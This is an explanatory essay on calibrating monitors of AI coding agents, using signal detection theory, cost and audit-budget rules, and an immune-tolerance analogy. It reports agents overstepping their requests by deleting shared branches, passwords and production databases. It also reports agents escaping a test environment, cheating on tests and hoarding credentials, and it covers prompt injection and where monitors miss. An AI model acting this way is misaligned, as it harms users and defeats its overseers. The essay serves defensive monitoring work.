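# Balancing False Alarms and Missed Threats in Monitors of AI Agents, with Lessons from Immune Tolerance

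## What monitors of AI agents do and the two ways they go wrong

An AI agent is a model that uses tools in steps, such as running a command or sending a message, and reads each result before choosing the next step. A monitor is a separate system, usually another language model, that reads the agent's activity and scores it for harm or flags it as harmful. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, already have a mode in which a monitor approves or blocks actions that a person would otherwise have to review. A monitor can err by flagging too readily, which stops legitimate work, or too rarely, which lets harm through. The immune system faces a similar problem because it must attack microbes but spare the body's own tissue.

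Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, a branch is a separate line of work. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, while others are on a shared server where colleagues may be building on them. The agent listed the shared branches, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may well have meant only the local branches.

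A correct flag here stops the command before it runs. The agent gets a refusal with a reason and can ask which branches the user meant, which takes perhaps half a minute.

Suppose instead that the user had named four shared branches and asked the agent to delete exactly those. The command could look much the same, but flagging it would be a false alarm, meaning a flag on harmless activity. According to Anthropic, the agent only has to retry once after a single false alarm. But Ferrao and Kumar (2026) point out in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* that repeated false alarms halt the agent's work until the user responds, and Claude Code hands control back to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Repeated interruptions also tire the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but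 reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most prompts concern safe commands, so some of those approvals reflect sound judgment, but the company suspects that many people approve by reflex.

If the monitor lets the original command through without flagging it, that is a miss, meaning a failure to flag harmful activity. The harm depends partly on whether anyone can recover the work. GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* describes a button that restores the branch behind a closed pull request (a proposal to merge a branch into the main code), but a colleague's half-finished branch may never have had a pull request. *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a chapter in the official Git book, covers other ways to recover lost work. Some misses can't be undone, such as the posting of a password file on a public website.

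Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful, so the base rate is 1%. The monitor gives each action a suspicion score and flags those that reach a threshold. It flags 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 20 of the 990 harmless ones.

- The miss rate, the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag, is 20%.
- Recall, the share of harmful cases that it does flag, is 80%, or one minus the miss rate.
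- The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is about 2%.
- Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 8 out of 28, or about 29%.

Raising the threshold can lower recall and the false-alarm rate but cannot raise either, and lowering it does the reverse. Changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error therefore risks increasing the other. To avoid that tradeoff, the monitor has to get better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

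### What a monitor reads, when it acts and what it can do

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by three choices: which part of the agent's record it takes as input, at which points it checks the record, and how it turns that input into a score.

The full record of one run, called the trajectory, consists of messages, tool calls and tool results. Many agents also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Anthropic's engineers let Claude Code's monitor read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They removed the agent's prose so that its account of an action cannot sway the verdict, and they removed tool results because hostile text enters through them. Restoring both made the monitor worse at catching overreach. When the engineers showed it only the tool calls, it missed less overreach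 than any other version, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, a monitor for reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating on the task) was far more effective when it read the chain of thought as well as the actions. The two findings are probably compatible. An agent that sets out to cheat often says so in its reasoning, whereas an agent that oversteps while trying to help has no bad intent to reveal. Written reasoning may not stay informative, however. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in this kind of monitoring but warns that it may be fragile. Ferrao and Kumar leave private reasoning out of their monitors for that reason.

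When a monitor checks matters as much as what it reads. Checking each action before it runs can prevent harm, but it delays every action checked. A monitor can instead score the record so far during the run, or review the finished trajectory afterwards, when it may be too late to stop anything. Ferrao and Kumar cite an OpenAI estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored.

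Pramod and colleagues define "too late" using a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall harmful goal. In their running example, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email, and at message 68 it mails out the stolen data. A flag at message 1 would disrupt the run before the agent had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft.

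After raising a flag, a monitor can block the action, attach a warning or refer the matter to a person. Claude Code does all three. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. A separate scanner puts a warning next to suspicious text before the agent reads it. After repeated blocks, Claude Code refers the matter to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

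Much research on monitors assumes a protocol called trusted monitoring, which Ferrao and Kumar credit to Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues. A weaker model that people trust not to cause harm scores the activity of a stronger, less trusted model. People then check the highest-scoring activity, up to the limit set by the audit budget, which is the share of activity that reviewers can check.

A monitor only helps if it is running and people act on its alerts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on those tests, and that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face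 breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on June 27, about two weeks before the breach, and that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. A monitor's measured miss rate would not count either failure. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Four sources of harm

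Anthropic groups the reasons an agent might take a dangerous action into four categories. The agent may overreach while trying to do what the user wants. It may misjudge what its action will affect. It may follow instructions that an outsider planted in a web page, file or email, an attack known as prompt injection. Finally, it may have aims of its own.

Overreach is the best-documented problem. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. Qu and colleagues treat this as an authorization problem, because the agent finishes the job it was given but does damage along the way. Over about 7,500 runs, three of the products overreached at least once in 5.4% to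 27.7% of runs. The fourth, which stops to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. They also cite real losses. In 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 an agent running in the coding tool Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS along with its backup.

Honest mistakes look similar from outside. The agent might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. It can be hard to tell who is responsible. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* mentions a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service after one of the company's AI tools reportedly deleted a hosting environment, though Amazon blamed human error.

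Monitors have little time to catch planted instructions. In the traces that Pramod and colleagues built, the harm window had a median length of two messages for prompt injections, compared with ten for attacks in which the user has the harmful goal. Anthropic's four sources do not include malicious users, and a monitor that judges an agent by the user's wishes is poorly suited to catching them.

There is less evidence of agents with aims of their own, and it is harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and confirmed no sabotage of safety research. OpenAI traces the July breach mainly to agents trying to cheat on a test, which sounds like extreme overreach. But it also found that some agents had stopped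 working on their own tasks and were gathering access and passwords for the benefit of a group of agents. That makes the line between overreach and having aims of their own look less clear than a list of four suggests.

Anthropic argues that blocking the action is the right response in all four cases. That seems correct for a single command, but the source still matters to whoever builds the monitor because different sources leave evidence in different places. Overreach shows up as a gap between the request and the action, while planted instructions appear in the tool results. An agent that has reason to hide what it is doing may leave no visible evidence.

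### Why the command alone does not settle the matter

The branch case shows the difficulty, because the same deletion is proper if the user named the branches and harmful if not. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test set for harm by coding agents, makes the same distinction. Deleting the temporary files that a task generated may be part of the request, but deleting unrelated files from the same folder goes beyond it. Its criteria are whether the user explicitly requested the outcome, whether a careful agent could have finished the task without it, and whether it breaks a normal expectation of safety.

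A monitor needs to consider the context of an action as well as whether it was permitted. A routine code upload becomes a leak if it goes to a public destination instead of the team's private repository, so Anthropic's monitor now checks the destination. It also checks for unsaved work before judging a command that would discard it.

Judging whether the user has permitted an action is harder than recognising that it is dangerous. An early version of the monitor let through 17% of real overreaching actions. When Anthropic examined these misses, it found that the monitor had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said covered the action. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

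### The immune system's version of the problem

T cells are white blood cells that do much of the body's detecting. As the Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025) explains, helper T cells patrol and alert other immune cells, and killer T cells destroy infected cells and can attack tumours. Each T cell carries receptors, surface proteins that fit particular shapes. These receptors mostly fit peptides, short pieces of protein that other cells display on their surface. Immunologists call the body's own molecules self, and those of microbes or other foreign sources nonself.

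The body builds T cell receptors by combining genes at random, which could in theory produce more than 10<sup>15</sup> different receptors. So some T cell will usually fit a virus that no human has met before. The same process produces receptors that fit the body's own peptides. The review *Multiple sclerosis* describes this problem as inherent, because the diversity that lets the immune system recognise so many foreign peptides also raises the risk that it will attack the body.

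Immune tolerance is the absence of an immune attack on a target, normally the body's own tissue. Central tolerance removes or diverts self-reactive immune cells while they mature, which T cells do in the thymus, an organ in the chest. Peripheral tolerance restrains the cells that escape into the rest of the body, partly through regulatory T cells. The review *Targeting the pMHC–TCR Interaction* calls peripheral tolerance a secondary check.

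Autoimmune disease, in which immune cells attack healthy tissue, is like a monitor's false alarm. An infection that spreads unopposed or a cancer that grows is like a miss. The two errors are linked in the immune system too. According to the review *Autoimmune disease*, the tolerance that protects tissue can also help tumour cells survive.

The immune system's distinction between self and nonself doesn't match the distinction between harmless and harmful. Tumours grow from the body's own cells, and the body tolerates the foreign microbes of a healthy gut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Immunology* (2016) reports at least half a dozen competing definitions of the immune self. It also describes a view that the immune response depends more on the context of an encounter than on whether a molecule is foreign. A monitor that treated familiar actions as safe and unfamiliar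 ones as dangerous would allow a familiar delete command aimed at the wrong branches and block an unusual one that the user had asked for. T cells also have no equivalent of a user's request, and Claude Code's monitor erred most often when judging that request.

The comparison with immune tolerance can suggest monitor designs to test, but it isn't evidence that they work. For example, T cells generally need a second signal before they attack, which is a reason to try adding a second check to a monitor. Counting false alarms and misses on the trajectories of real agents would show whether the check is worth adding.

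## Setting the alarm threshold from costs and base rates

Someone has to set the alarm threshold for a monitor that scores an agent's actions. Radar engineers faced the same decision in the 1940s, when operators had to tell the echo of an aircraft from random noise, and signal detection theory grew out of their work. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies the theory to cancer scans, cracks in aircraft wings and predictions of violence. The theory also applies to monitors of AI agents with little change.

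### How overlapping scores cause both errors

Swets and colleagues explain the theory with a test for glaucoma that measures pressure inside the eye. In their invented figures, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes give readings from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either kind of eye, so any threshold in that range will produce some mistakes.

A monitor's scores for harmless and harmful actions overlap in the same way. Harmless actions mostly score low and harmful ones mostly score high, but some, like the two branch deletions, look much the same. On a graph, one curve can show how often harmless actions get each score, a second curve can show the same for harmful actions, and a vertical line can mark the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of the area under the harmless curve that lies to the right of the line, and recall is the same share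 for the harmful curve, so moving the line changes both together.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces the plot to radar research after the Second World War. A monitor that guesses produces a diagonal line, because it flags harmful and harmless actions equally often. A better monitor's curve bows towards the top left corner, where recall is high and false alarms are few. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

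The simplest version of the theory assumes that both sets of scores follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread. One number then describes how well the monitor separates them: d′, pronounced "d-prime", the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If the threshold sits t standard deviations above the harmless average, then

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t) and recall = Φ(d′ − t),

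where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z.

Take a monitor with d′ = 3. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires t = 2.33, which gives a recall of Φ(0.67), or about 75%. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires t = 3.09, and recall drops to Φ(−0.09), or about 46%. The same formulas give the recall of weaker and stronger monitors:

| d′ | AUROC | Recall at 10% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
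|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 76% | 37% | 14% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 96% | 75% | 46% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99.7% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

The monitor misses more than half of all harmful actions at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even though its AUROC is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. AUROC averages over the whole ROC curve, including thresholds so low that nobody would use them.

Real monitors show the same gap. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that combine visible text with a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text. At thresholds meant to keep false alarms under 5%, a monitor for high-stakes requests with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of its targets, while a monitor that predicts refusals, with a lower AUROC of 0.935, caught 72%. The comparison is loose because the two tasks differ. Gao also retrained a version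 of the refusal monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms rose from 78% to 81%. That experiment was exploratory, and a similar attempt at 5% made recall worse.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Suppose a team can put a cost on each error. Let π be the base rate, C<sub>F</sub> the cost of a false alarm and C<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss. An action gets score s, and given that score it has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × C<sub>F</sub> on average, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Letting it through costs p × C<sub>M</sub> on average. Flagging is at least as cheap when

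p / (1 − p) ≥ C<sub>F</sub> / C<sub>M</sub>.

The probability p depends on the base rate as well as on the score. Bayes' theorem separates the two:

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × L(s).

Here L(s) is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common the score s is among harmful actions than among harmless ones. In the glaucoma example, the curve for diseased eyes is about twice as high as the curve for healthy eyes at a reading of 30, so the likelihood ratio there is 2. Combining the two lines gives the rule: flag when

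L(s) ≥ [(1 − π) / π] × [C<sub>F</sub> / C<sub>M</sub>].

Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Their fuller version adds the benefit of a correct pass to the cost of a false alarm, and the benefit of a correct flag to the cost of a miss. The likelihood ratio at a threshold equals the slope of the ROC curve at that point, so a team can find the best threshold by finding where the slope equals the optimal likelihood ratio.

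In the branch-deletion case, a false alarm wastes about half a minute. Suppose a miss destroys a colleague's full day of work, which loses roughly 1,000 times as much time, and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. The cutoff is then 9,999 × 1/1,000, or about 10, so the monitor should flag any action whose score is at least ten times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. An action exactly at that cutoff has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, but that is just high enough to justify the interruption because a miss loses about 1,000 times as much time as a false alarm.

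For the monitor with d′ = 3, this puts the threshold 2.27 standard deviations above the harmless average. Over a million actions, 100 of them harmful, it compares with other thresholds as follows, counting one false alarm as one unit of cost:

| False-alarm rate | Recall | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 50,000 | 9 | 58,800 |
| 1.2% (the cost rule) | 77% | 11,700 | 23 | 34,900 |
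| 0.1% | 46% | 1,000 | 54 | 54,600 |
| 0 (no flags) | 0% | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |

The base rate affects the cutoff as much as the costs do. In a worked example from the US National Academies, 10% of the people in a screening programme have a disease, a false positive takes away 0.05 years of life and a correct detection adds 0.5 years. The best cutoff is where the slope of the ROC curve is (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9, which is near the middle of most ROC curves. If only 1 person in 10,000 had the disease, the same values would require a slope of about 1,000, and the programme would have to ignore all but the most extreme results.

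Converting a monitor's raw score into a likelihood ratio requires running the monitor on labelled examples and counting how often harmful and harmless actions receive each score. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and average several ratings, but an 8 is not necessarily ten times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. If a monitor reports a probability instead, that number may reflect the mix of harmful and harmless cases in its training or test data. If half the cases in a test set are harmful, a well-calibrated score of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same score means a probability of harm of about 0.09%.

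### Why most flags on rare harm are wrong

At the threshold with the lowest cost, the monitor in the table raises about 150 false alarms for every harmful action it catches. This happens because harmful actions are rare, and it happens with good monitors too.

A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate performs better than d′ = 3 allows. If it watches 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, it correctly flags 90 of the harmful ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which is 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct. People often expect a much higher figure because they read "1% false-alarm rate" as "1% of alarms are false", a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

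*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a site with a few dozen machines that produce 1,000,000 log records a day. With two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, 1 record in 50,000 is suspicious. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At that rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would be right in 58% of its alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the staff would get about 100 false alarms a day and no more than 2 real ones.

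Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits how useful such a detector can be. In the example of a million actions, raising recall from 90% to 100% adds ten correct flags and leaves precision at about 1%. Keeping recall at 90% and cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% raises precision to 47%. Under the equal-variance model, however, 90% recall at the lower false-alarm rate requires a d′ of 5. Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement and found that several detectors raised ten to a thousand times too many false alarms, though a few came close to meeting it.

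The same calculation applies to results for agent monitors. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language-model judge that caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. In its test set, 8.1% of runs were rogue, and at that base rate about 60% of the judge's flags are correct. *StepShield* treats 8.1% as realistic, but in many deployments the rate is probably far lower. At a base rate of 1%, about 15% of the same judge's flags would be correct, and at 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1 in 500 would be. A monitor that matched fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue runs but also flagged 78% of harmless ones, so a flag raised the probability that a run was rogue only from 8.1% to 8.9%.

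Low precision doesn't by itself make a threshold wrong. Under the cost rule, 150 false alarms per catch were acceptable because the cost of a miss was so high. But the rule assumes that every false alarm costs the same, which is a weak assumption when people read the alarms. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships, which suggest that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. He adds that nobody had run such experiments in computer security. If reviewers start to skim, each extra false alarm makes them more likely to dismiss a real one. The cost of a false alarm then rises with the number of false alarms, and the best threshold is higher than the simple rule suggests.

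*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set a waiting time before the response.

### Setting the threshold from an audit budget

A team may know how many flags its reviewers can read each day but not the cost of a miss. It can then set a maximum false-alarm rate and look for the test with the best recall within that limit. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that this test again flags cases whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff is now set so that the false-alarm rate equals the maximum, which requires neither the base rate nor the costs.

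An audit budget sets the limit. If reviewers can check a share b of all activity, the flags have to fit within it:

b = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate.

When harm is rare, the first term is tiny, so the false-alarm rate is almost equal to b. Suppose 100 of a million daily actions are harmful and reviewers can check 1,000. If the monitor with d′ = 3 flags 1,000 actions, about 954 will be false alarms and 46 will be harmful.

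Pramod and colleagues use this approach to compare monitors. They cap the false-alarm rate at 10% and report each monitor's recall under that cap. They avoid F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, because it changes with the share of harmful cases, which is far higher in a benchmark than in real use. The 10% cap makes sense for comparing monitors, but it would permit almost 100,000 false alarms on a million mostly harmless actions.

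Any limit on reviews implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor with d′ = 3 has a likelihood ratio of about 118 at its threshold. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that threshold would be the best one only if a miss were about 85 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that believes a miss is 1,000 times as bad is reviewing too little. If it raised the budget from 1,000 actions a day to 10,000, it would catch about 29 more harmful actions, with roughly 310 extra reviews for each. If each review takes half a minute, each additional catch would take about two and a half hours of work and prevent a miss that the team considers as bad as losing a colleague's full day.

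#### Making sure the limit holds

The obvious way to set a threshold for a 5% limit on false alarms is to score a sample of harmless cases and pick the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of them. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method on 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, and the true false-alarm rate stayed below 5% only about half the time. Because the threshold only just meets the limit on the sample, it can exceed the limit on new cases if the sample's scores happen to be lower than usual, which is about as likely as their being higher.

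To fix this, the team leaves a safety margin that depends on the sample size. They score harmless cases that the monitor wasn't trained on, sort the scores and use one near the top as the threshold. A formula based on the binomial distribution gives how near the top that score must be to keep the chance of breaking the limit below, say, 5%.

As Gao points out, a team needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of harmless cases will trigger an alarm. Suppose the team sets the threshold at the highest score among its sampled harmless cases. If more than 5% of all harmless cases scored above that level, the chance that none of 59 sampled cases did so would be below 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 4.8%. With 58 cases, the chance could exceed 5%. The same arithmetic gives 299 cases for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%. One of Gao's tests had only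 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the sample. Gao calibrated monitors for prompt injection on 100 harmless cases, with enough margin to certify a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. On the test cases, the rate was between 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculated that a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, and concluded that the test cases differed from the calibration cases.

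A false-alarm limit must also apply to the unit that the team reviews or stops. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per action and errors are independent, a harmless run of ten actions has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and a run of twenty has a 64% chance. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any step.

Errors tend to cluster, which slightly reduces the number of episodes affected. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector for agent leaks that has a nominal flag rate of 5% per call. If flags were independent, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one, but only 59% did. That rate is tolerable if a flag sends one call to a reviewer, but far too high if it halts the agent. A stricter threshold, set per episode, caught only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak.

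### When costs or base rates are unknown

The cost rule suits automatic responses whose false alarms do about the same harm each time, such as a block after which the agent can try another approach. It also lets the threshold vary with the stakes. The monitor should flag the publication of a password file on weaker evidence than the deletion of a branch that GitHub can restore, because missing the publication may do much more harm.

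The Neyman–Pearson rule suits human review, where capacity is fixed, and cases where a new model or attacker could suddenly change the base rate. Its limit on false alarms holds at any base rate, as long as harmless activity stays the same. But the rule ignores stakes unless the team sets separate limits for different actions, and it will raise as many false alarms as the limit allows even in a month when the agents do nothing harmful.

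A team can also use both methods by calculating the threshold with the lowest cost and then checking whether reviewers could handle the flags. If they couldn't, the team has to set the threshold from its review budget, and the implied price shows how much the shortage of reviewers costs.

Rough estimates are often good enough for the cost rule, because only the product of the two ratios matters. Suppose a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, but the base rate could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The right cutoff is then between 1 and 100. For the monitor with d′ = 3, recall would be 93% at a cutoff of 1 and 49% at a cutoff of 100. When the base rate is this uncertain, a middle cutoff limits the extra cost. If the team picks 10, its total cost is about twice the lowest possible when the true base rate is at either end of the range. If it picks 1 and the base rate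 is actually 1 in 100,000, its total cost is more than ten times the lowest possible.

Reviewers can narrow the range by checking a random sample of actions, including ones the monitor didn't flag. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen actions and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This doesn't work well for very rare harm, since ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks.

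The ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is partly a value judgment, so data alone can't settle it. It may help to ask the people affected how many interruptions they would accept to prevent one loss. Natural selection settled a similar trade-off for the immune system without anyone choosing a ratio, but any threshold a team sets implies one, even if the team never states it. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) makes this point about a popular way of setting thresholds for medical tests, which is to maximise recall minus the false-alarm rate. This method always puts the cutoff at a likelihood ratio of 1, which at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 amounts to treating a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

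When a team has not yet agreed on costs, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* recommends comparing two monitors over the range of thresholds that people might plausibly use. If one monitor does better throughout that range, the team can choose it and settle the costs later.

### Moving the threshold and improving the monitor

Changing the threshold only moves a monitor along its ROC curve, whereas better discrimination raises the whole curve.

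Swets and colleagues describe a study that raised the ROC curve for breast cancer diagnosis. Six general radiologists read 118 mammograms in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer, based on their own ratings of those features. The AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, recall rose from 67% to 80%. The radiologists could instead have kept recall at 67% and cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%. Changing only their threshold could not have achieved either improvement.

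For monitors, such a gain can be worth more than a large increase in reviewing. With d′ = 3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, recall is 46%. Accepting ten times as many false alarms raises it to 75%, while improving the monitor to d′ = 4 raises it to 82% with no extra false alarms.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can fall without the monitor getting better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones. One developer reported on a set of rules that blocked 50.0% of harmful agent sessions and 48.8% of matching harmless ones. Some of the rules reacted to ordinary administrative work, such as running a command with administrator rights, and one of these fired on 33 harmful and 33 harmless sessions. After the developer demoted those rules, the monitor blocked only 4.7% of harmless sessions, but also only 9.1% of harmful ones. The developer concluded that the change had not improved the monitor and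 had only exposed how little it could distinguish in the first place.

That verdict is slightly harsh. Before the change, a block was about 1.02 times as likely in a harmful session as in a harmless one, and afterwards it was 1.9 times as likely. Under the equal-variance model, d′ rose from about 0.03 to 0.34, a real but very small gain. At d′ = 0.34, catching 75% of harmful sessions would mean blocking about 63% of harmless ones. If 1 session in 10,000 were harmful, a block from the revised rules would be justified only if a miss cost at least 5,000 times as much as a false alarm. At the ratio of 1,000 in the branch example, switching the blocking off would minimize expected cost.

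## How immune systems settle the same trade-off

The immune system also needs a threshold for attack. Natural selection sets it, because animals whose immune cells attack too readily or too rarely tend to leave fewer descendants. Evolutionary biologists have used signal detection theory to work out where that threshold should be.

Metcalf and Graham (2018), in *Schedule and magnitude of reproductive investment under immune trade-offs explains sex differences*, start from the overlap between host and pathogen molecules. Pathogens that resemble their hosts are harder to detect, so evolution makes the two sets of molecules more alike. An immune system that recognises more pathogens will then also attack more of its own tissue. Downie, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history*, cite evidence that stronger reactions to foreign molecules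 accompany stronger reactions to self, but add that few studies have looked for this trade-off directly.

### Survival as a sum of four risks

Let f be the chance that the immune system attacks when there is no infection, which is its false-alarm rate. Metcalf and Graham assume that recall (which they call sensitivity) rises with f along a simple curve:

recall = 1 − exp(−γf).

Here γ measures how well the immune system distinguishes pathogens from self, much as d′ measures how well a monitor distinguishes threats from normal behavior. With γ = 4, recall is 33% at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 86% at a false-alarm rate of 50%.

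If i is the chance of being infected, an animal's chance of surviving to the next age is

survival = exp(−[h<sub>0</sub> + (1 − i) × f × h<sub>F</sub> + i × (1 − recall) × h<sub>M</sub> + i × recall × h<sub>R</sub>]).

Each h is a mortality hazard, which for small values is roughly the probability of dying from that cause.

- h<sub>0</sub> is the background hazard from everything unrelated to infection or immunity.
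- (1 − i) × f × h<sub>F</sub> is the hazard from attacks on the body when there is no infection.
- i × (1 − recall) × h<sub>M</sub> is the hazard from infections that the immune system misses.
- i × recall × h<sub>R</sub> is the damage that the immune response does while fighting a real infection.

More sensitivity raises the second and fourth terms and lowers the third. Survival is highest where the slope of the ROC curve equals

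[(1 − i) / i] × [h<sub>F</sub> / (h<sub>M</sub> − h<sub>R</sub>)].

This is the same rule that weighs false alarms against misses in monitors, with harm measured in deaths. The infection risk replaces the base rate, and the harm of a miss is the harm from an undetected infection minus the harm that fighting it would have done anyway.

Downie and colleagues use hazards of 0.15 for the background, 0.1 for a false alarm, 0.3 for a miss and 0.01 for a justified response, with γ = 4. Those values give the following results for a single age group:

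| Infection risk | Best false-alarm rate | Recall | Survival at the best setting | Survival if it never attacks | Survival if it always attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 78.2% |
| 20% | 27% | 66% | 82.4% | 81.1% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 71% | 94% | 82.3% | 71.9% | 81.9% |

At an infection risk of 20%, an immune system that always attacked would be worse than having no immune system. At 60%, always attacking is nearly as good as the best setting. At 5%, the best setting is never to attack. Under the rule, attacking requires evidence about 6.6 times as common in infected animals as in healthy ones, and the strongest evidence on this curve is only 4 times as common. Real immune systems do fight rare infections, presumably because some pathogen molecules provide much stronger evidence. Downie and colleagues chose these values to compare species on equal terms, and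 the table shows the direction of each effect but doesn't estimate any animal's actual false-alarm rate.

When infection is fairly rare, the best response to a worse detector can be to act on it less often. If γ fell from 4 to 2 at an infection risk of 20%, for example, the best false-alarm rate would drop from 27% to 19%, and recall would drop from 66% to 31%.

### Age, lifespan and the strength of the attack

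The formula for the best threshold does not include the background hazard. A short-lived species and a long-lived one would therefore need the same sensitivity if the risk of infection were the same at every age.

These models use one threshold for life, so lifespan starts to matter when the risk changes with age. In that case, Metcalf and Graham look for the threshold that maximises the population's growth rate, which combines survival and fertility at every age. Survival early in life counts for more because an animal that dies young loses all its future offspring. If infections mostly affect the young, selection favours high sensitivity, even though the survivors will suffer more self-attack as adults. High adult mortality strengthens this effect because fewer animals live long enough to be harmed by the false alarms, while high fertility late in life weakens it.

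Metcalf and Graham use this reasoning to explain why females of many species, including humans, detect pathogens better but suffer more autoimmune disease. In their model, extra risk of infection or death while bearing and raising young can make a more sensitive threshold optimal. They propose ways to test the idea but have not yet tested it.

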